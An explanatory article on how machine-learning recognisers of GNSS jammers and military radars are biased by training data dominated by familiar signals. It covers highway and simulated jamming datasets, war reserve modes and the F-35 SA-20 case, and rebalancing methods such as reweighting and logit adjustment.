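# Training-data bias in jamming and radar signal recognition, and the failure to recognise new threats

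## How machines recognise jammers and radars, and what counts as a new signal

Radio-signal recognition means identifying, from a received signal alone, the type of transmission and the kind of device that sent it. Users of satellite navigation need it to recognise jammers, which drown out the satellites' faint signals with interference. Aircrews and intelligence analysts need it to recognise radars, because a radar's type and current activity indicate how much danger they face. The older tool is a stored list of known emitters (devices that transmit, such as radars, radios and jammers), and the newer one is machine learning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed more than 600 papers, most of them from the preceding five years.

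A recogniser is a model that identifies the type or source of a radio signal. It depends heavily on the recordings and simulations it was trained on, and most such collections consist mainly of familiar threats. A recogniser can therefore score highly in tests and still miss a rare signal or mistake a new signal for a familiar one.

### From antenna to answer

*Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (Heublein, Raichur and colleagues, 2025) describes a "jammer speed trap" on a bridge over a German highway. GNSS, or global navigation satellite system, is the general term for systems such as GPS and Galileo. Many toll systems track trucks by GNSS, and a jammer in a truck can keep the toll system from detecting the truck.

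The station's antenna receives two GNSS bands, and a rise in received energy triggers a 20-millisecond recording. The receiver takes 62.5 million samples a second, so each recording holds 1.25 million. Each is an IQ sample, a pair of numbers that together give the signal's amplitude and phase at that instant. Software then cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, computes the power at each frequency in each slice, and sets the results side by side to form a spectrogram, an image of signal power by time and frequency. *SPOC-Net* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another study of GNSS jamming, uses slices of 6.4 microseconds that start half a microsecond apart. The highway station passes the image to ResNet18, an 18-layer neural network for image recognition, which assigns it one of 11 labels. Three of the labels mean "no interference" against backgrounds of different intensity, and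 the other eight each name a kind of interference.

Identifying the type of jamming matters because countermeasures depend on the signal's structure. A notch filter, which removes a narrow slice of frequencies, suits interference that stays in a narrow band, but a signal that sweeps across many frequencies needs other processing. Zeng and colleagues therefore identify the signal before choosing a suppression method. The highway station also uses the waveform as a fingerprint of the jammer, which helps to locate the vehicle.

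Five basic jamming types recur throughout this literature, and each has a typical look on a spectrogram with time running from left to right. Single-tone jamming appears as one steady horizontal line, and multitone jamming as several parallel lines. A chirp, whose frequency changes steadily with time, produces sloping tracks that may repeat. Pulsed jamming appears as intermittent marks, and partial-band noise as a band of random texture across part of the frequency range. *SKANet* (2026) uses these five types and mixtures of them, for a total of nine classes.

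How clearly any of these patterns stands out depends on the jamming-to-noise ratio (JNR), which compares the average power of the jamming, $P_J$, with that of the background noise, $P_N$:

$$\mathrm{JNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_J}{P_N}$$

At a jamming-to-noise ratio (JNR) of 0 decibels, the jamming and the noise have equal power. At 10 decibels the jamming has ten times the power of the noise, and at −20 it has a hundredth. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the same measure for any signal of interest. White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, recorded radar pulses from 12 software-defined radios and trained networks to tell the individual devices apart. They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines missed and mistaken identifications and counts every device equally. The best network scored above 0.98 out of 1 at an SNR of 25 decibels, but performance fell towards random guessing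 at 0 decibels. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without the SNR or JNR at which they were measured.

Radar recognition more often starts from measured pulses than from images. USAFA's *Reading — Electromagnetic Support*, a lesson from the US Air Force Academy, describes how this works in a radar warning receiver, which tells an aircrew which radars are illuminating their aircraft. Typically four antennas, one per quadrant, feed a receiver that reduces each pulse to a "pulse descriptor word", a short record of its frequency, width, arrival time, direction and power. Pulses from many radars arrive jumbled together, so the processor first sorts them into groups that share a frequency, direction and width. Within each group it subtracts successive arrival times to find the pulse repetition interval, which the lesson ranks as the most diagnostic measurement. It then compares the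 group's measurements with a library and sends the resulting name to the cockpit display and the countermeasures. Sorting is itself a research problem, and *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (2025) applies neural networks from audio processing to separate signals that overlap in both time and frequency.

### Library matching and learned recognition

A threat library is a stored list of known emitters and their signal parameters. The textbook *ELINT* (short for electronic intelligence) describes identification as comparing measured parameters with the limits expected for each type of emitter. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) call this a "memory game". This method worked well while a radar's hardware fixed its waveform and designs changed over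 decades. Radars that generate their waveforms in software can now switch to waveforms that no library contains. Some owners also keep a war reserve mode, an operating mode they don't use until a conflict so that nobody can record its signals beforehand.

A neural network replaces the list of limits with a function that it learns from labelled examples. For the highway station, experts labelled the snapshots by hand, with the help of the receiver's own readings of signal strength and gain. During training the network computes a score for every class, and an algorithm compares the result with the expert's label and adjusts the network's internal weights so that the correct class scores a little higher next time. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into confidence values:

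$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the confidences are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the recogniser outputs the first class. The confidences always add up to one (apart from rounding), so no share is left for the possibility that the signal belongs to none of the three classes.

The older method, comparing a signal with a library, has the advantage that it can fail to find a match. Vedula and colleagues recount that when this happened, operators recorded the partial or missing match for later analysis. A closed-set recogniser must assign every signal to a known type, so it cannot report that nothing matches. Casterline, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management*, find that both methods depend on past observations: matching requires that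 somebody has already observed the signal, and a network trained purely to classify can output only the labelled classes. An open-set recogniser can also label a signal "unknown", much as a library comparison can return no match.

In return, a neural network doesn't need engineers to pick its parameters by hand. This matters more as waveforms grow more complex, because telling two emitters apart can now take dozens of measurements. Both methods are slow to correct. Specialists interviewed for the RAND study said an update to an aircraft's threat library takes six months to prepare on average, or a week or less in an emergency. In the worst case, the necessary intelligence never arrives. To extend a neural network, engineers must collect and label new examples and then retrain it, a process that Casterline and colleagues also describe as lengthy.

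### Test sets and error rates

Developers divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the model and its settings. They leave the test set untouched until the end, when they use it to calculate the published score. Zeng and colleagues keep the sets strictly separate and freeze every setting before the final test, because a test recording that has influenced an earlier choice no longer gives an independent check.

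A confusion matrix shows where a recogniser goes wrong. Each row stands for a true type, each column for an answer, and each cell gives the share of that type's signals that received that answer. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Casterline and colleagues published a matrix for 24 simulated types of communication signal, two of which they had kept out of training to stand in for unknown types. No known type could be the correct answer for these two, so the researchers added columns for "unidentified" signals and for new groups that their method had found by itself. The method put about 90% of the signals of one held-out type, and 88% of the other, into a new group of their own.

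Two rates summarise a recogniser's errors on a yes-or-no question such as "is this a jammer?". The detection rate is the share of real jammers that it reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless signals that it reports as jammers. When harmless signals vastly outnumber jammers, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of the alarms false. The first highway dataset contains 197,574 snapshots without interference and 253 with it. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 198 false alarms, so more than four in ten alarms would be false even if the recogniser detected every jammer.

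To decide whether a signal is unknown, a recogniser usually computes a score and flags the signal if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unknown signals but also wrongly flags more known ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random unknown signal scores higher than a random known one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but an operator has to choose one threshold, and the AUROC does not show how many false alarms that threshold will produce.

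### Five kinds of novelty

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) defines novelty relative to a system's training data, so a radar that analysts have catalogued for decades is still new to a recogniser whose training set omits it. Machine-learning researchers commonly distinguish two cases, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls semantic shift and covariate shift. In semantic shift, a new category appears, such as bicycles in images given to a vision system trained without them. In covariate shift, familiar categories appear under changed conditions, such as at night. Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. This division is too coarse for jammers and radars, for which it is useful to distinguish five kinds of novelty.

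A known type of signal can appear with new parameter values. Chirps, for example, vary widely. In a large test hall, Heublein and colleagues recorded interference with bandwidths that differed by a factor of 600, at signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 10 decibels. A broad chirp would be new to a recogniser trained only on the narrow end of that range, even though the recogniser already has a label for chirps.

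Known types can also appear in a new combination. Five types, active alone or together, give 31 possible combinations. Zeng and colleagues work with 16 mixtures of two or three types. They train on ten and hold back six for the final test, so the test uses new mixtures of familiar types.

A new type is a waveform that belongs to none of the labelled classes. The two held-out signals in the confusion matrix above serve as new types in an experiment. In the field, a new type could be a jammer design that nobody has yet recorded.

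The fourth kind is a new tactic, meaning known signals sent in a new order or with new timing. Casterline and colleagues describe a problem in which the receiver can identify every pulse it detects but does not know in advance how the emitter hops between frequencies or how long it stays silent. In their illustration, the signal jumps from channel 4 to channel 7 between its fourth and fifth bursts. A recogniser that classifies one pulse at a time could identify every pulse correctly and still miss the change in behaviour.

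Lastly, a known signal can arrive in a new environment or through a new receiver. Heublein and colleagues recorded the same interference through two different antennas placed side by side, and the same chirp produced a different pattern in each antenna's spectrograms. Time and temperature may also matter, so White and colleagues repeated their recordings on a second day and again with the transmitters at a different temperature. However, their first results come from a single session, so they don't show how well networks trained on one session would perform on another.

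The boundaries depend partly on how engineers set up the recogniser. If each mixture is its own class, as in *SKANet*, an unlisted mixture has no correct label and amounts to a new type, whereas a recogniser that reports each ingredient separately can still give the correct answer. War reserve modes can also fall into more than one category. Rohde & Schwarz's *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems*, a manufacturer's brochure on electronic warfare (EW), defines these modes and lists changes that can put an emitter outside a threat library. New frequencies and repetition intervals are new parameter values, new modulation techniques may make a new type, and new hopping schemes change the order and timing. Saying that a recogniser "handles new threats" is therefore nearly meaningless without specifying which of these changes it was tested on.

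### Rare signals and unknown signals

A rare signal has few training examples, while an unknown signal has none. When Heublein and colleagues regrouped the first highway dataset to compare it with their other datasets, one class of interference had seven training examples and two test examples. The recogniser has a label for this rare class and can in principle identify it correctly, but two test examples can hardly show whether it does, because the measured detection rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

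Developers can help the system recognise a rare type by collecting more recordings, adding altered copies of existing ones, or giving each example more weight during training. Reweighting may raise the detection rate for a type with seven examples, but an unknown type has no examples to copy or weight. The recogniser therefore needs a way to label a signal "unknown", and an analyst needs to examine the signals it flags. Once the analyst has captured and labelled one recording of a new type, it becomes a rare type with one example in the next training set.

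## Why collected signal data is mostly about familiar threats

Few of the signals that an adversary could send ever become labelled examples. Somebody has to transmit the signal, a sensor within range has to record it, the owner of the recording has to share it with the people who train the recogniser, and an analyst has to give it a name. If transmitters send a certain type of signal $T$ times while sensors are listening, the expected number of training examples is

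$$E[n] = T \times p_{\text{record}} \times p_{\text{share}} \times p_{\text{label}}$$

where each $p$ is the proportion of signals that pass that step after passing the earlier ones. Suppose that sensors record one transmission in ten, owners share every recording, and analysts can name half of them. A type that goes out 10,000 times then yields 500 examples, and a type that goes out 20 times yields one. A zero at any step means no examples at all, however long the sensors listen. Familiar signals have an advantage throughout: they are on the air often, engineers design sensors with them in mind, and analysts already have names for them.

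### What is on the air, and what researchers may transmit

In peacetime, radar crews transmit what they need for routine surveillance and training, so foreign receivers can record only those signals, and only if they are close enough. In February 2022, eight days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 12 American F-35 fighters arrived in Germany. *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (Defense News, 2023) reports that their main task was to collect electronic data from missile systems and aircraft across Eastern Europe. The jets also flew from Estonia, Lithuania and Romania but did not enter Ukraine, so they could collect only signals that reached them from a distance.

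Researchers who lack a signal could in principle transmit it themselves. But Heublein and colleagues note that causing interference to satellite navigation (GNSS) is strictly prohibited, and they needed special permission from the authorities for their outdoor recordings. For a second highway dataset, near Braunschweig, they made 21 test drives past two roadside stations at speeds of up to 180 kilometres an hour. They placed one handheld jammer in various parts of the car and plugged another into the cigarette lighter. All the deliberate interference in the resulting 16,480 snapshots comes from those two devices, so more drives would have added new speeds and distances but no new jammer.

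The same team had far more freedom to produce interference indoors. In the test hall, a signal generator at one end produced six types of interference and an antenna at the other end recorded them. Only 576 of the 41,968 recordings from the first indoor campaign (1.4%) contain no interference, compared with 99.9% at the first highway station. The mix in each dataset therefore depends heavily on who controls the transmitter, and neither figure is an estimate of how often jamming affects receivers in ordinary use.

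Controlling the transmitter also means that much of the data comes from a single setup. About 70% of the group's roughly 1.5 million published recordings come from one signal generator in one hall, recorded through one antenna. The generator varied the bandwidth and strength of the interference widely, but these recordings contain only the six waveforms that the team chose to generate.

### The German highway dataset

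The first highway dataset shows in detail how recording and labelling shape a collection. *Bayesian Learning-driven Prototypical Contrastive Loss for Class-Incremental Learning* (Raichur, Heublein and colleagues, 2024) used the dataset to test a method for teaching a network new classes a few at a time. The bridge station described earlier collected the data by monitoring the GNSS bands E1 and E6 and storing a 20-millisecond snapshot whenever the received energy rose.

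Experts labelled the snapshots by setting thresholds on two of the receiver's readings. The first, the strength of the satellite signals relative to the noise, falls when a jammer drowns them out. The second, the automatic gain control, reduces the receiver's amplification when the incoming power rises. Eight of the 11 classes contain interference, including pulsed signals, noise, single tones and multiple tones. Some of these labels are expert judgements. For example, Raichur and colleagues describe one snapshot as showing "a potential chirp jammer type".

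Each interference class has between 9 and 79 snapshots. Together they total 253, or 0.13% of the dataset, compared with 197,574 snapshots without interference. The whole dataset covers about 66 minutes of radio signal, of which about five seconds contain interference. The smallest class lasts less than a fifth of a second. Raichur and colleagues used 64% of the snapshots for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing, which leaves the smallest class with about six training examples. With counts this uneven, a classifier can get the rare classes wrong and still score well overall.

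The station's design also limited what the dataset could contain. A jammer too weak to set off the energy trigger left no recording, and a 20-millisecond snapshot cannot show how a signal's behaviour changes over several seconds. Almost everything the trigger recorded turned out to be harmless, so it was hardly too strict in general, but it could still miss an unusual threat because it responded to energy rather than novelty.

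Labelling narrowed the collection further. Interference that moved neither of the two receiver readings past its threshold could easily have ended up in a "no interference" class. If a waveform resembled none of the eight interference classes, the experts would have had to recognise it as new before they could create a class for it.

Some of this work can be automated, but automation may favour familiar signals even more strongly. Heublein and colleagues used pseudo-labelling, a technique that saves a lot of manual work. They trained four copies of a network on the labelled part of their data and had them vote on the unlabelled part. Whenever the vote on a snapshot was confident enough, they added it to the training set under the winning label and retrained the networks. If the signal is of a new type, the vote may not be confident enough to add it to the training set, or it may be confident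 but wrong, so that the signal is added under an existing label.

The research team probably supplied the jammers counted on the German road. Heublein and colleagues write that the station recorded "eight different jammer types placed in a car", which matches the number of interference classes. If the team did supply them, the 253 snapshots mainly reflect which devices it owned and how often it drove past the bridge. The dataset would still be a realistic record of how the jammers' signals look from a roadside antenna, but a toll operator couldn't use it to learn how common those devices are or which others are in use.

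### Equal counts and narrow coverage

Armed forces generally classify their recordings of foreign radars, because publishing one would reveal to the radar's owner what those forces have collected. A military laboratory may therefore hold examples that no university has seen. Civilian data is scarce too. Before releasing their own recordings, Heublein and colleagues knew of no public reference dataset of GNSS interference in real-world conditions, and they found that earlier studies had relied on synthetic data or data from controlled laboratories.

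Simulation is the usual way around these obstacles. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated the training data for *GAC-KAN*, a study of small recognisers for consumer devices, because real jamming is difficult to capture in diverse conditions. Simulation requires neither a permit nor an adversary's cooperation, but researchers have to decide which signals to model. The *GAC-KAN* team chose six: the five basic jamming types and a chirp whose frequency rises and falls like a sine wave. *SKANet*, which has the same first author, builds all its mixtures from five of those six. Reusing a list makes studies easier to compare, but a type missing from the list can stay missing from one study to the next.

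Simulated datasets avoid the highway dataset's most obvious defect because researchers can generate as many examples of each class as they like. In *Radar Active Jamming Recognition under Open World Setting*, Zhang, Zhao and Bu (2023) used MATLAB to generate nine types of radar jamming. No type is rare in their dataset, which has 1,000 examples of each type at each of 12 jamming-to-noise ratios from −4 to 18 decibels, for a total of 108,000.

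The choice of jamming types still favours familiar ones. Zhang, Zhao and Bu concentrated on suppression jamming, which drowns a radar's echoes in noise, because they consider it the most widely used kind. They left deceptive jamming, which imitates real echoes, for later work. Their simulator produced equal numbers of examples of each type, but they acknowledged that an imbalanced training set is inevitable in most cases, so users of real recordings can seldom expect the same balance.

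Equal counts also say nothing about the variety within each class. To make one example, a simulator first picks a class $k$, then picks parameters $\theta$ such as bandwidth and pulse length, and finally generates a signal $x$ with random noise. The probability distribution of the training signals is therefore

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \int p(x \mid \theta, k)\, q_k(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of examples in class $k$, and $q_k(\theta)$ is the distribution of the simulator's parameters for that class. Balancing the dataset sets every $\pi_k$ to $1/K$ but leaves $q_k$ unchanged. If $q_k$ allows only one bandwidth, a million examples of the class will all have that bandwidth.

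Something similar happens in *SKANet*, whose dataset contains 1,000 examples of each of its nine mixtures at each JNR. Four of the mixtures include a chirp, which makes 4,000 chirp recordings at each JNR. According to the published settings, every chirp sweeps across 10 megahertz in one millisecond. The noise, the relative power of the two components and the accompanying signal vary, but the chirp's slope does not. Likewise, every pulsed signal repeats at the same interval, six times per recording, and is on for about 30% of the time. A recogniser trained on the simulated set may have learned to recognise only chirps with that slope, and a test set from the same simulator would not reveal this.

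Zhang, Zhao and Bu varied their parameters more, but still within limited ranges. Their comb jamming, which consists of several narrow bands of noise side by side, always has between two and four bands, so the data contains no comb with six. To limit the influence of noise, they trained the network only on examples at the upper end of the JNR scale, from about 12 decibels. Most of the noise levels in the dataset therefore appeared only in testing. Because software generated every signal and the noise around it, none of the nine classes contains the distortions of a physical transmitter or receiver, even if all the classes are the same size.

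### War reserve modes and the F-35 case

Most of the gaps described so far are unintended results of cost, law or convenience. Radar owners also create gaps deliberately by keeping some modes, called war reserve modes, off the air until a conflict. This sets $T$ to zero in the equation at the start of this section.

This secrecy means that crews get less live practice with a mode they aren't allowed to transmit, and engineers have fewer chances to find its faults. F-35 pilots face a similar trade-off. They told Air Force Times that they wanted more simulators, partly so that they could rehearse manoeuvres they don't want to show in the open.

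Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the 388th Fighter Wing, described a possible encounter with a war reserve mode during the same F-35 deployment in a March 2023 interview with Air Force Times, carried by Defense News. He said his jet did not identify an SA-20, NATO's name for a surface-to-air missile system of the Russian S-300 family, although he knew what it was and intelligence had placed one at that location. He said the system was "operating, potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before". The jet flagged the object, and personnel updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft. According to the article, NATO aircraft could then recognise and locate the system.

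Andrle described a failure to identify a system, not to detect it, since the jet could hardly have flagged an object it had not sensed. He said only that a war reserve mode was "potentially" the cause, and an ordinary mode that nobody had yet recorded would have looked the same to the pilot. He also said that the jets had performed "very, very well" at locating and identifying missile sites. He gave no frequencies or pulse measurements and did not explain how the aircraft identifies radars. His account is therefore evidence of a gap in stored data, but it is little evidence of how a neural network would have handled the same signal.

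Defence Security Asia's later retelling, *F-35 Inability to Detect Russian S-300 Frequencies "Alarming"*, exaggerated the failure. It reported a failure to identify as a failure to detect, and claimed that the jets could not detect all the Russian air defence systems in Ukraine. It also quoted Andrle as saying that air defence units "could mask their presence in the field". That quotation is not in the original article. The nearest passage is the reporter's own remark that air defence systems have "digital ways of evading notice", so a paraphrase may have become a quotation. The EurAsian Times retelling kept the more favourable part of the interview, in which the F-35s found and identified missile sites and passed their locations to the alliance.

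A radar that no sensor detects adds nothing to a training set, but a sensor can record a radar it cannot identify, and an analyst can turn that recording into a training example. In Andrle's account, the radar's name came from intelligence about what was at that location. Without that intelligence, analysts would have had an unfamiliar signal with no reliable label.

### Why wartime novelty is not a random draw

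If wartime signals were random draws from the same mix as peacetime signals, gaps in a large collection would be fairly harmless. A type that makes up a share $q$ of all transmissions is absent from $n$ independent recordings with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a signal type accounts for one transmission in a thousand, the probability that 10,000 recordings contain no example of it is about 1 in 22,000. Any type still missing would almost certainly be rarer than one in a thousand, so it would seldom appear when the recogniser was in use.

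This reassurance no longer holds when a transmitter's owner withholds some signals. A war reserve mode can have a share of zero before a conflict and become one of the most common signals on its first day. Collecting ten times as many peacetime recordings would not help, because the formula assumes that $q$ stays the same. The owner also has reason to withhold the modes that differ most from those already on record, since a mode that matched an existing library entry would offer little surprise. The wartime signals that are most dangerous to misidentify may therefore be the least familiar. Zhang, Zhao and Bu add that an enemy may invent new jamming patterns, which nobody could have collected beforehand.

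A radar's transmitter and antenna restrict its frequencies and power, and a reserve mode still has to do the radar's job, such as tracking an aircraft, so it will probably share some features with known modes. The mode also becomes less surprising with use, because each transmission gives opponents a chance to record it, as the F-35 case suggests. Its owner therefore has a reason to save it for a moment when even a short delay in identifying it would matter. A recognition system's score on randomly chosen peacetime recordings doesn't measure its performance at such a moment.

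### Where familiar data is the right data

Much real interference comes from common, cheap devices. Heublein and colleagues attribute the recent growth of GNSS jamming to cheap, easily obtained devices, and *SKANet* points to the widespread use of personal "privacy protection" jammers. A toll operator who meets the same few jammers every week has good reason to train a recogniser mainly on those. If all mistakes are equally serious, a recogniser does best when its training data reflects how often each type occurs. A dataset with equal numbers of every type can be less realistic, because it makes rare jammers look as common as cheap chirp devices.

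The strength of this defence depends on the threat and the consequences of an error. Even cheap equipment changes. Heublein and colleagues expect new jammer types to appear unpredictably, and programmable radios, which *SKANet* mentions as another source of interference, can switch waveforms through software. Without a proper survey of jammers in traffic, it is also hard to know how closely any existing dataset matches the real mix. A toll operator may be able to tolerate these uncertainties, since missing an unusual jammer may mean little more than an unpaid toll, but an aircrew can lose its aircraft to a single unidentified missile radar, however rarely that signal appeared in peacetime.

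## How a skewed training set makes a recogniser miss rare signals

Training reduces a network's average error over all its examples, so a class with very few examples has little influence on the result. *Few-Shot Learning with Uncertainty-based Quadruplet Selection for Interference Classification in GNSS Data* (Ott, Heublein and colleagues, 2024) lists the class counts for the first highway dataset. The smallest class, noise jamming, has nine snapshots.

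*Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of image recognition, defines the imbalance ratio as the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Three standard photograph collections in the survey have ratios of 256, 500 and 996. The highway dataset's ratio is about 14,800, even though its snapshots without interference are split into three classes. Methods that work well on the photographs may therefore work less well on the highway data.

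### How common classes dominate training

The usual measure of error during training is the cross-entropy loss. For one example, this is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct class, so a confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training algorithm minimises the average over all $n$ examples:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,L_k$$

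Here $x_i$ is a signal, $y_i$ is its correct class, $n_k$ is the number of examples in class $k$, and $L_k$ is the average loss within that class. Each class's weight is proportional to its size, so noise jamming gets 9 parts in 197,827, or less than 0.005%.

To reduce the loss, the algorithm computes its gradient, which gives the direction and strength of each adjustment. For one example with loss $\ell$, the gradient with respect to the score $z_k$ is

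$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) analyses training on imbalanced data through gradients of this form. An example has a strong effect while the network's confidence in the correct class is low, and a weak one once that confidence approaches 1.

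A simplified recogniser has only two answers, "no interference" and "noise jamming", and starts with a confidence of 0.5 in each. Each training example pushes the scores towards its own label with a strength of 0.5. These pushes total 98,787 towards "no interference" and 4.5 towards "noise jamming". Until the network learns a feature that separates the two classes, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to raise the "no interference" score for every signal.

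As the common class's score rises, each common example pushes less and each rare one pushes up to twice as hard as before. The two effects balance when the network's confidence in noise jamming has fallen to 9 in 197,583, the share of noise jamming in this two-class dataset. The network can improve on this constant answer by learning what noise jamming looks like, but it has few chances to. Training algorithms usually process examples in small random batches. With batches of 64, only about one in 340 would contain a noise-jamming snapshot, and every example in the others would push the noise-jamming score down.

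### How the training frequencies enter the decision

Even a perfectly trained network would favour the common classes. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a signal $x$ belongs to class $k$:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,\pi_k}{\sum_{j} p(x \mid j)\,\pi_j}$$

The term $p(x \mid k)$ measures how well the signal fits the class, and the prior $\pi_k$ is the frequency of the class. Cross-entropy training moves the network's confidences towards these probabilities. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) writes the resulting confidences as this same product, with the class frequencies of the training set as the priors. A recogniser that picks the most probable class will therefore choose a rare class $r$ over a common class $c$ only if

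$$\frac{p(x \mid r)}{p(x \mid c)} > \frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}$$

If the three highway classes without interference count as one, a recogniser that always answers "no interference" is right 99.87% of the time. For noise jamming, the ratio on the right is 197,574 divided by 9, so the recogniser names noise jamming only when the signal fits it about 22,000 times better than it fits "no interference". In natural logarithms, the common class has an advantage of 10.0, or 9.6 if only the largest of the three highway classes is counted.

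The size of this effect depends on the strength of the signal. Suppose a recogniser relies on a single measurement that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 without interference and 4 with noise jamming. With equal priors, the best threshold is halfway, at 2, and the recogniser detects 97.7% of the jammed snapshots. The highway priors move the threshold to 4.5, above the jammed average, and the detection rate falls to 31%. If stronger jamming raises that average to 8, the detection rate with the same priors is 99.7%. A recogniser trained on skewed data can therefore detect most strong examples of a rare type but miss most of the weak ones.

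### Resampling and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to change how often the training algorithm uses each class. One general rule draws class $k$ with probability

$$q_k = \frac{n_k^{\gamma}}{\sum_j n_j^{\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the classes keep their natural frequencies, and with $\gamma = 0$ each appears equally often. Oversampling balances the classes by repeating examples of the rare ones, and undersampling does so by discarding examples of the common ones. *No One Left Behind* (2023) notes that resampling can make a network overfit the rare classes (learn their few examples too closely) or underfit the common ones. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that balanced sampling helps a network learn useful features only when the content of the examples is closely related to their labels. This is a concern for the highway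 data, because each spectrogram also contains satellite signals and background noise unrelated to the type of jammer.

Developers can instead keep all the examples and multiply the loss of each one by a weight $w$ for its class:

$$L_w = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{y_i}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

In the ideal case, weighting each class $k$ by $w_k$ is equivalent to replacing its prior $\pi_k$ with one proportional to $w_k\pi_k$. Weights of $1/n_k$ make all the priors equal. However, Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, cite studies in which these weights performed poorly on large real-world datasets and were replaced by the milder $1/\sqrt{n_k}$. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) describes the same two weightings for a related problem, recognising ships by their underwater noise.

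Cui and colleagues derived a third weight from the idea that additional examples of a class become increasingly redundant. They imagine a class as a space with room for $N$ distinct examples. If the examples so far cover a volume of $E_{n-1}$, the next one falls inside the covered part with probability $E_{n-1}/N$ and adds nothing. Otherwise it adds one unit. The expected volume after $n$ examples, which they call the effective number, is then

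$$E_n = 1 + \beta E_{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Each example receives a weight of $1/E_n$, or $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^n)$. With $\beta = 0.9999$, $N$ is 10,000, so the 197,574 snapshots without interference count as 10,000 and the nine noise-jamming snapshots still count as nine. A noise-jamming snapshot therefore weighs about 1,100 times as much as one without interference. Cui and colleagues use the same $N$ for every class because they lack the information to set it for each one. Developers have to tune $N$, and it does not measure how varied the signals really are.

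The table applies these weights to the highway counts, again with the three background classes merged. The last two columns use the bell-curve example above, so they illustrate the trade-off and are not measured results.

| Weighting | Relative weight of a noise-jamming snapshot | How many times better the signal must fit noise jamming | Detection rate | False alarms in 197,574 snapshots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
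| None | 1 | 22,000 | 31% | fewer than 1 |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 112 | 197 | 75% | 90 |
| Inverse square root | 148 | 148 | 77% | 110 |
| Effective number, β = 0.9999 | 1,100 | 20 | 90% | 600 |
| Inverse frequency | 22,000 | 1 | 98% | 4,500 |

The first corrections greatly improve detection and add a modest number of false alarms. The last step, from the effective-number weight with β = 0.9999 to full balancing, would add less than one detection on average among the nine jammed snapshots and about 3,900 false alarms.

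A real network may respond less predictably to reweighting. A large network can learn to assign almost all probability to the right answer for every training example, and its gradients then approach zero. A weight multiplies the gradient, so at that point it has little effect. Large weights can also disrupt training earlier on, and *No One Left Behind* names difficult optimisation as the main drawback of reweighting.

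### Adjusting the scores or retraining the final layer

Logit adjustment corrects the scores directly ("logit" is another name for a class score before the softmax). Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, proposed it in two versions, one for use after training and one for use during it. After training, the recogniser picks the class with the highest value of

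$$z_k - \tau\log\pi_k$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\tau = 1$, noise jamming gains 10.0 points and "no interference" gains almost nothing. If their original scores were 5 and 12, the new ones are 15 and 12, and the recogniser's confidence in noise jamming rises from 0.1% to 95%. As *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains, subtracting the full logarithm minimises the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of all classes regardless of their size. With $\tau = 0.5$, noise jamming gains 5.0 points, the same shift as ideal inverse-square-root weighting.

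The second version puts the priors into the training loss:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{z_y+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+\tau\log\pi_j}}$$

The added terms favour common classes during training, so the network does not need to favour them in its own scores. After training, the recogniser uses only the network's own scores. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives both versions and applies the method to snake photographs, with 6,472 images of the most common species and five images of the rarest.

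Adjusting the scores after training avoids retraining the network, but it relies on accurate confidences. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts* notes that the correction is exact only if the network reproduces the true probabilities for the training data, which no real network does. The priors inside a trained network may also differ from the class counts, so *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates them from the network's average confidence in each class. When added to networks with a retrained final layer, this correction raised accuracy slightly, from 49.63% to 50.09% on one photograph collection and from 71.22% to 72.55% on another.

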